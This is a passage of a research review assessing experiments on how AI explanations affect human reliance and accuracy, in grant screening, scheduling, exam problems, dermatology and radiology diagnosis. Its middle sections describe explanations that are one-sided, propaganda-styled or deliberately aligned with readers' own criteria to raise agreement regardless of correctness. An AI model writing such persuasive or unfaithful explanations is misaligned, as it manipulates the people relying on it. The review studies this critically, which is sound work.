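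But reviewers chose how much to click, so the comparison is not randomised. As Lane and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer who already doubted a rejection had a reason to look for evidence against it. Reviewers also had to choose the failed criterion when they rejected a proposal, and this extra step may partly explain why clicks and rejections went together. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, reviewers who clicked more agreed with it more often, whichever kind of advice they had. At best, then, a closer look protected people when the application contained a fact that could settle the matter.

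AI can make mistakes even on factual criteria. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports an audit of the screening tool that the organisation later put into live use. Staff agreed with 70 of 80 verdicts, but when both they and the tool had rejected a proposal, staff found at least one of the tool's stated reasons wrong 53% of the time. The most common mistakes concerned fit with the challenge and use of technology, both of which count as objective criteria in the experiment. A reviewer who checked only a mistaken reason, and saw that it was false, might pass a proposal that should have failed. Staff considered 63% of the tool's written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided it was not ready to send them.

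### Nurses who looked elsewhere but decided the same

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses, which measure attention more precisely than clicks do. The 16 participants worked at a hospital, 12 as ward managers or assistant ward managers and four as nurses. They reviewed a shift plan for 22 fictitious nurses and accepted or declined six changes suggested by a program, such as replacing a shift with a day off. Each participant did this once with explanations and once without, in varying order.

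With explanations, participants typically spent 23.7% of their looking time on the advice, up from 18.8% without them, and 63.5% on the schedule, down from 71.2%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the advice against the schedule by eye. This looks like the first half of the process the MIT Solve researchers propose, but the second half did not follow, since participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same. With or without explanations, more confident participants tended to accept fewer suggestions.

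The two experiments are compatible because their explanations had little in common. The rule-based scheduling program scores each plan for staffing gaps and broken regulations, and proposes changes that improve the score. Its explanation names the part of the score that improves most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". This explanation is short, faithful and not written to persuade, and a ward manager can check it by counting the people on a shift. Some of the change in gaze also occurs because a panel with more text takes longer to read.

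The result shows that people can look less at the evidence without becoming more compliant, so a shift of attention alone is weak evidence of overreliance. It doesn't show that looking less was harmless, because Rollwagen and colleagues did not record which suggestions were good, and people who accept the same number of suggestions may be accepting worse ones. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a change of half a suggestion or more in the number accepted.

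### One strict adviser and one contest

The harm a persuasive explanation can do, and who it affects, depends on whether the AI tends to wrongly reject proposals or wrongly pass them. In the experiment, GPT-4 was instructed to let nothing doubtful through, so its mistakes would tend to be wrong rejections, and greater compliance meant losing good proposals. MIT Solve's live tool, by contrast, rejects outright only in clear cases and passes doubtful proposals to staff. In eight of the ten disagreements that the audit found, the tool had passed a proposal that people rejected. Persuasive explanations from such a tool would mainly waste the outside judges' time. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which reposts a news report on the 2026 revision, notes that reviewers also went along with GPT-4's approval of proposals the experts found poor.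 In the 2024 figures, though, explanations did not make people any more likely to follow advice to pass, so it is hard to attribute those approvals to the explanations.

The experiment used a single model, which is now well over two years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so uncritical agreement with them does less harm, but they may also write more persuasively and lead more people to agree uncritically. The data can't show which effect would be larger.

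Every reviewer who got a narrative for a given proposal read the same one. The central result therefore comes from explanations of only 17 proposals, and different texts might have produced a larger or smaller effect. The paper's overall test of the three conditions also treats the 3,002 decisions as independent, although the same people and proposals recur in them, so the results look somewhat more certain than they are. The estimate for subjective rejections still holds when the researchers account for differences between reviewers and between proposals.

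The standard of quality is also open to question. The judges' ratings are opinions, and they come from the same organisation that wrote the rubric and supplied many of the expert reviewers. If GPT-4 rejected a proposal the judges liked, that is a mistake by the contest's own standards. This is a reasonable test of a screening process, but it doesn't show that the project would have improved anyone's health. Lane and colleagues worry in the 2025 version that narratives may filter out "transformative innovations" that don't fit standard frameworks. The judges may also have marked down the most unusual projects, so finding out would require following the rejected ones for years.

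In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference to an AI agent without having to decide who was right. They had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with the agent's help and make a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, the specialists chose between two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for whichever one a coin flip had picked. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Since a coin picked the option, they can't have agreed because the agent knew which was better. But no group saw the agent's preference without its argument, so the trial doesn't show how much of the deference the argument produced.

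## Accuracy when the reader cannot easily check the explanation

Measuring what an explanation adds to a prediction requires a comparison group that sees only the prediction. Laura Marusich and colleagues included one in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online and gave each of them 20 short profiles. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Every profile came with a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 68% of the time for students and 74% for incomes.

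For each task, one group of 40 saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 40 also read an explanation by GPT-4o. For one group, GPT-4o was told only to write an explanation, for another to use "a persuasive style", and for the third to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right.

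Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive text to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy was similar in all four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance did rise, though only the neutral explanation clearly increased it over the bare prediction (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, reliance on GPT-4o's wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on its right ones, and in some groups more.

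Reliance can rise while accuracy stays flat if the losses from following more wrong advice cancel the gains from following more right advice, as in the invented screening example in the opening section. But the two may not have cancelled exactly here. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, an explanation that made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, would raise accuracy by 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain that small. The flat result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest one like the 2.9 points in the used-car experiment.

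### Wording that persuades

The propaganda-style text seems to have produced slightly less reliance than the neutral text. In one example, GPT-4o described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants did not find such text convincing. The prompt asked for fallacies, so the arguments were probably weaker as well as more emphatic, and most people can recognise this style as an attempt to sway them. Participants also took longer to answer after reading the propaganda-style text, even though timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

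The neutral text was also one-sided, but less obviously. The same manager's profile listed only 28 hours of work a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earned a high salary. GPT-4o's neutral explanation offset this with the claim that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, although the profile didn't mention a bonus.

Because the prompts changed the reasons along with the style, the experiment can't separate their effects. Other researchers study wording itself. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) varied the tone of explanations, for example between formal and humorous, with the AI acting as an assistant, a second opinion or an expert. In *User Compliance and Awareness towards Persuasive XAI*, Braca, Shahu and colleagues (2026) examine whether people notice the rhetoric in a model's explanations and whether they comply.

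An explanation can also persuade by citing criteria the reader already uses. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested this on 167 people in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* Participants first made decisions without AI, which the researchers used to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. They then saw AI predictions with explanations that ranged from showing only the AI's real criteria, through blends of the two, to showing only the participant's, while the predictions stayed the same.

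When participants' own criteria made up at least 75% of the blended explanation, they agreed with the AI significantly more often about strangers' incomes and about whether someone would want a second date. For dating, a 25% share was enough to increase agreement. Such explanations are unfaithful by design, so the extra agreement can't have come from learning how the AI worked.

On a third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. Similarly, in the scheduling experiment, Rollwagen and colleagues found that nurses who considered the system more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71), although explanations did not change how many suggestions they accepted. When Yang and colleagues later told their participants about the adjustment, 71.8% objected to its use for defendants, and 95.2% said such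 a system should disclose it.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ran three experiments with science and engineering students and paid them for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students did visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

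The second experiment gave ten such puzzles to 100 students in five groups of 20. The third gave ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to 80 students in four groups of 20. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six of the ten. With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a recovery only when someone rejected the AI's mistake and found the correct answer, which earlier sections call productive override. If *r* is the recovery rate, accuracy becomes *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

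| Task and support | Right advice followed | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Puzzles: model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

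On the puzzles, students who read explanations recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80. Each group had 20 students, with four wrong answers per student. The difference in recovery across all four kinds of AI support was not quite significant (p = .055), and overall accuracy did not differ reliably either.

The two groups also received advice from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, supplied the answers and reasons in the explanation group, while a specialised image model supplied the answers and probabilities in the other. The students may have found one model's mistakes easier to spot. A failure to recover from a wrong AI answer also does not always indicate credulity. Unaided students solved only 24.6% of these puzzles, so many who distrusted the AI's answer would have been unable to find the right one themselves.

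The explanations helped on the LSAT questions. Students who read them answered 72.5% correctly, well above the AI's 60%. They followed more of the AI's right advice and recovered from more of its wrong advice. Their accuracy advantage over every other group is statistically strong. The recovery result is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, probably by mistake. Probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

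According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". In August 2026, the researchers replaced this claim with the conclusion that the best support depends on the task. The 16.2% and 37.5% figures stayed in the paper.

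The new claim fits the data better. The LSAT result is hard to reconcile with a general paradox, and even the difference in how often students followed correct advice on the puzzles could be due to chance (p = .210). But the puzzle result is easier to retell than the conclusion, and SmarterArticles opens with the two percentages and gives the p-value later. Citing the 16.2% as proof that explanations hide errors relies on a claim its authors have withdrawn.

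### Trust in wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer at all. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents each time they judged accurately. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and the other four groups also saw some form of explanation.

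The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among the answers a person accepts. In the notation of the accuracy formula, this is (1 − *p*)*w* divided by reliance.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | False trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
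| Model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

A one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, 58.0% compared with 54.2%. False trust still fell because they also accepted many more right answers. In the table, discernment, the ability to tell right answers from wrong, was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and the model's full working did as well as the two-sided text. This doesn't support the abstract, which describes the one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and concludes that only the two-sided ones improved discernment.

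Palod and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that false trust was highest without an explanation, and attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, so differences in discernment of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance. The experiment offers some evidence that two-sided text reduces acceptance of wrong answers, but little evidence that one-sided text makes people worse judges than no text.

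### When explanations spread the truth

The best evidence that explanations can improve judgement comes from people explaining things to one another. In *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024), 466 Americans answered 15 financial questions and made 6,910 recordings of their reasons. One question was how much savings earning 2.5% interest would buy after a year of 3% inflation. Another 1,103 people answered the same questions, then received one speaker's answer, either alone or with the recorded explanation, and answered again. Speakers could earn a bonus only if the listener chose correctly, so they had no reason to mislead.

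Seeing another person's answer raised accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%, and hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. All of the additional gain came from listeners who had been wrong and were paired with a speaker who was right. They switched to the right answer 42.8% of the time without the explanation and 55.8% with it. Listeners who had been right and were paired with a speaker who was wrong switched about 23% of the time either way. Explanations thus helped right answers spread but neither helped nor hindered wrong ones. In their 2026 revision, Graeber and colleagues are more cautious about the overall benefit, writing that explanations "somewhat" improve average accuracy.

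Correct answers came with better arguments. When the speaker was right and the listener was wrong, 55.8% of explanations contained a sound argument. In the opposite case, 4.7% did, and about half were fallacious. But the researchers estimate that the kind of argument accounts for at most a quarter of the difference in how truths and errors spread, while the explanation's detail, organisation and nuance account for about 60%.

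Bad arguments could still persuade people. More than half of the people who wrongly thought that actively managed funds earn higher net returns argued that such funds adapt quickly to the market. Hearing this argument made listeners who had the right answer over 20 percentage points more likely to change their minds.

Written transcripts kept about 62% of the effect when the speaker was right, so it does not depend entirely on the voice. The effect may still not carry over to language models. People who are wrong about finance tend to give thin explanations, and listeners seem to notice. A language model can write a detailed, orderly paragraph for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so readers lose that clue. Graeber and colleagues warn that richer explanations may not be more accurate when speakers want to persuade.

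On the exam problems, participants called the model's full working unhelpful in 43.5% of cases. They rejected most of the answers in those cases, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. They called the polished arguments for an answer, which a second model wrote afterwards, unhelpful in only 17.0% of cases, and their judgements in those cases were no better than chance. The messy working may have contained signs of error that were missing from the later arguments, although the chance-level result comes from only about 34 judgements.

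Developers can also train a model to write explanations that lead people to the right decision. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 21,263 human guesses about whether a person or an AI had written a short online post. Each post came with a list of features to look for. They used the guesses to build a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a post and its list. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, to write lists that the simulator predicted would lead people to guess correctly.

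In a new experiment with 1,277 people, accuracy was 63.8% with the trained explanations, compared with 51.2% with the same model's ordinary explanations and 50.2% with none. Training the model on people's preferences among explanations brought no comparable gain. In a second test, people guessed an American politician's party from a speech, and were right 61.7% of the time with trained explanations and 50.7% with none.

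Readers may have been able to infer a verdict from these explanations, even though none stated one. For posts that an AI had written, 81.4% of the trained lists pointed to features that people associate with AI. The figure was below 40% for every other method, because ordinary explanations tended to list signs of human authorship whoever had written the post. Readers may therefore have improved by inferring the verdict, without examining the post more closely. No group saw the model's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show how much the list helped beyond the verdict itself.

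### The cost of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose maze experiments appeared in the opening section, argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort and benefit of working on the task themselves against those of relying on the AI. In five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the AI easy enough to be worth the effort.

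The exam experiment paid participants little for the effort of checking answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have earned an average of 12.5 cents per problem, since half of the answers were right. Perfect checking would have added only another 12.5 cents, even when it required solving a university-entrance chemistry problem.

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a path through a maze is slow to find but quick to check, so a person can accept the AI's path if it works and solve the maze themselves only if it doesn't. The type of question matters as much as the type of explanation. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit proves very little, because the reader needs the shortest path to each to compare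 them. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear advantage of that kind. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided what counted as verifiable after the results were known.

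The theory fits the experiment by Marusich and colleagues well. Whether a student passes depends partly on things no profile contains, so a reader can confirm that the student missed only two classes but not that the prediction is right. The same applies to MIT Solve's subjective criteria, where narratives had their effect. The theory also fits *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a news-labelling study in which explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in an article were more persuasive. Participants sided with the AI and became more confident even when its label differed from the reference label. They could check that the evidence was in the article, but this did not show whether the label was correct.

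The LSAT result does not clearly support the theory. A reader seems able to check each step of a written argument against the question, but one of the 24 results that Fok and Weld classed as unverifiable came from an experiment on logical reasoning with written rationales, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that same paper. Either people can verify such rationales and the classification is wrong, or they can't and the theory does not explain why ChatGPT-5's rationales helped so much. Both the experts' and ChatGPT-5's explanations were written, so the medium does not explain why ChatGPT-5's helped more.

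The visual puzzles are also hard to reconcile with the theory. A rule such as "each row adds one shape" should be easy to test against the picture, much like a path through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers find it hard to turn words back into spatial patterns. This is plausible, but they did not measure how long checking took or whether anyone tried to check. A theory about the effort of checking is hard to refute if researchers estimate that effort only after they know whether the explanation helped. The maze studies avoided this problem by varying the difficulty directly, but none of the experiments with written rationales did.

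The financial questions suggest a second way explanations can help. Listeners could judge some arguments on their merits, but an explanation's richness mattered more than its soundness, so many listeners were probably treating detail as a sign that the speaker knew the subject. This works even when listeners can't check the explanation, as long as knowledgeable speakers give fuller ones. A language model's fluency is much less closely tied to its accuracy, so its readers depend more on being able to check.

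Explanations that are easy to check also do little for accuracy if they tell readers nothing new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people were poor at detecting deception on their own, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations contained little useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and accuracy hardly improved.

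Readers' ability to check an answer also depends on what they know. In the exam experiment, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time when they said they knew the solution and 46.7% when they said they could not solve the problem.

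## How doctors and medical students respond to explained diagnoses

Doctors should catch more wrong AI diagnoses than lay people do if knowing a subject helps people judge an AI's answers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups on photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They conclude that written explanations made wrong advice more harmful to lay people, while doctors resisted it. The evidence is stronger for the harm to lay people than for the doctors' resistance.

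### Lay people judging moles

The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). An image classifier gave a verdict on every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence. The other groups also saw a heatmap of the photograph, three similar photographs, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

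The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's verdict, whether right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reasons to a lay person in short bullet points. GPT-4V therefore wrote justifications for verdicts it had not reached, with no information about how the classifier had reached them. Its text was closer to a list than to connected prose, but it served the same purpose as a narrative explanation.

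The table shows how far accuracy changed from what participants achieved without AI, in percentage points.

| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the losses in the first and last rows as 14.6% and 21.1%. The paper gives the same figures, but as percentage points. The extra loss with written reasons is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.035).

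Each participant saw ten right verdicts and only two wrong ones, so the reasons led to more extra correct answers (about one for every two people) than extra mistakes (about one for every eight). Overall accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher with reasons than with the verdict and confidence alone, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

GPT-4V rarely invented visible signs and more often applied a real medical criterion to a feature that was ambiguous or only partly present. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign that participants had just learned about in a tutorial. A participant who checked the photograph might well have seen the asymmetry and become more confident in the wrong answer.

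Readers also had trouble recognising poor reasons. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, poorly rated text still improved lay participants' accuracy by 11.7 points more than poorly rated heatmaps did. This helped the participants, but it suggests that they responded more to the presence of reasons than to their quality.

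### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average, were given a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin disease and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases.

AI advice raised that figure by 21.5 points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the verdict and confidence alone and 17.7 points with GPT-4V's reasons. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the data are compatible with the reasons doing anything from reducing the gain by 21 points to increasing it by 4. On average, clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction, as Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the experiment does not establish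 that explanations made physicians less accurate.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but it is weak evidence that physicians rejected bad advice. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, while the lay participants, who had two options to choose from, started at about 70%. Accuracy would also stay the same if a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

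In Zewe's article, lead author Orson Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible for a doctor looking at a familiar disease, but in this experiment the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong.

A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students depended more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers classed more of the students as deferential, by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.037). But they classed participants as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. That includes people who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then made a different mistake, which is easy to do when the answer could be any of hundreds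 of diseases. The gap may therefore exist partly because physicians know more dermatology.

Physicians who read GPT-4V's reasons had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 for physicians without AI. The higher figure comes from only about 26 physicians, judging by its p-value. When the AI was wrong, their confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did with the other three displays combined, but for lay people, written reasons made that match worse.

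Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, when it came with written reasons. Even if physicians do resist wrong explanations, that resistance may depend on forming an opinion before reading them.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

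Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, typing the answer in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the other three read GPT-4 output in different formats.

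For the standard format, the researchers asked GPT-4 only to diagnose the patient. For the differential format, they asked for five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a short justification for each. For the step-by-step (chain-of-thought) format, they asked for one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of disease in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started inside the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step answer gave this diagnosis and explained how the long blindness, the mass and the pattern of spread each supported it. The standard answer was metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", which is a melanoma of the eye. The differential answer listed five options, with metastatic carcinoma first,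 and did not include melanoma.

The step-by-step format connects each finding to an inference, so a radiologist can check for weak steps. In this case, the step headed "Pathological Confirmation" was weak. GPT-4 wrote only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, and the case description contained no laboratory result. A radiologist could notice that the confirmation was missing and still accept the diagnosis because of the other findings.

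The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.

| | Standard | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly different from zero. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those shown the standard output (p = 0.04) and 9.7 points better than those shown five diagnoses.

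Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses far less often with it than with the lists of five diagnoses, but about as often as with the standard output. Its advantage over the standard output must therefore come mainly from something other than helping them catch errors.

Some of the 7.2-point difference arose because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. That extra correct diagnosis would account for 4.5 points if radiologists accepted it 90% of the time and would all have missed it otherwise. Its true contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have solved the case anyway. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often in the step-by-step format.

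The researchers tried to separate these effects in two ways. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage. As they point out, this removes the cases in which the format made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better than the standard one (p = 0.016). A hospital choosing a prompt can count the whole 7.2 points as a benefit, but it is much less settled whether longer reasoning makes the same diagnosis more useful.

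The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a diagnosis comes without reasons. The standard output averaged 63 words, and in the melanoma case it gave reasons based on the scans, although the paper describes it as a diagnosis without explanation. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with one of about 190 words.

The poor result for five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors normally consider several possibilities to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses not on it. The melanoma case shows how that could happen. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in this format, compared with four or five in the others, and the additional errors may have been harder to spot.

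### Medical students paid for their accuracy

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how much an explanation changes a reader's beliefs. They recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 written cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. About half of the students also saw clinical reasons for the advice, for example that a patient had the characteristic signs of appendicitis.

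The students' pay depended on the probabilities they gave. With *q*<sub>i</sub> as the probability for diagnosis *i*, and *x*<sub>i</sub> as 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the others, the score was:

2 − Σ(*q*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>)²

A student who put all their points on the right diagnosis scored 2, one who put them all on a wrong diagnosis scored 0, and one who spread them evenly scored 1.2. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. Accurate answers also increased a donation to patients.

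When GPT-4o was right, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. Because GPT-4o was usually right, the overall effect was a gain of 3.3 points. (The abstract of a working-paper version, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, but these do not produce the overall gain it reports. The figures of 6.3 and 4.9 do.)

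The effect was largest when GPT-4o disagreed with the student's first diagnosis. The percentages below are the average probability for the correct diagnosis.

| Situation | Before advice | After bare advice | After explained advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student wrong, GPT-4o right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right, GPT-4o wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |

In the second row, advice without an explanation lowered the students' belief in the correct diagnosis by 44 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14. As in the MIT Solve experiment, most of the effect came from the advice itself.

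Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think GPT-4o was. Let *b* be the probability a student gives to GPT-4o's choice beforehand and *p* the probability that GPT-4o is right. If its errors fall evenly on the other four options, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of:

*bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)/4)

A student who initially gives every diagnosis a 20% probability should raise GPT-4o's choice to 73%, because GPT-4o is right 73% of the time. A student who raises it to 90% is treating GPT-4o as if it were right 90% of the time. Explanations raised the accuracy that students implicitly attributed to GPT-4o from 83.9% to 88.2% when its advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The students gave wrong advice less weight than right advice, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but explanations made both more persuasive by similar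 amounts.

Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, at least as much when GPT-4o was wrong as when it was right. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when GPT-4o showed probabilities for several diagnoses and by 3.1 points when it named only one.

Beginners may benefit even less. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct explanations were not significantly better than none.

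### Physicians who could read the sources

An AI can also support its answer by citing medical texts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook and gives the relevant passages to a language model. CORA showed the passages it cited but wrote no explanation. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

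The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them after CORA gave a wrong answer. Their ratings of the passages were closely related to whether they changed their minds.

| When physician and CORA disagreed | A passage seemed supportive | No passage did |
|---|---:|---:|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
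| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is the "false reliance" of the title. It covers only 48 decisions, and it does not show that the citations caused the physicians to defer. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to rate a passage as supportive. No group saw the answer without passages or reconsidered its own answers without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations, the answer or a second attempt.

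### Whether expertise protects the reader

The experiments differ in more than their readers, which limits what a comparison can show.

| Readers | Form of answer | Comparison for the explained advice | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lay people | Two options | Verdict and confidence | 17% |
| Primary care physicians | Free text | Verdict and confidence | 21% |
| Radiologists | Free text | Shorter or differently arranged reasons | 20–35% |
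| Medical students in China | Probabilities for five options | Same kind of advice without reasons | 27% |
| Physicians in dermatology | Multiple choice | Only their own earlier answers | about 14% |

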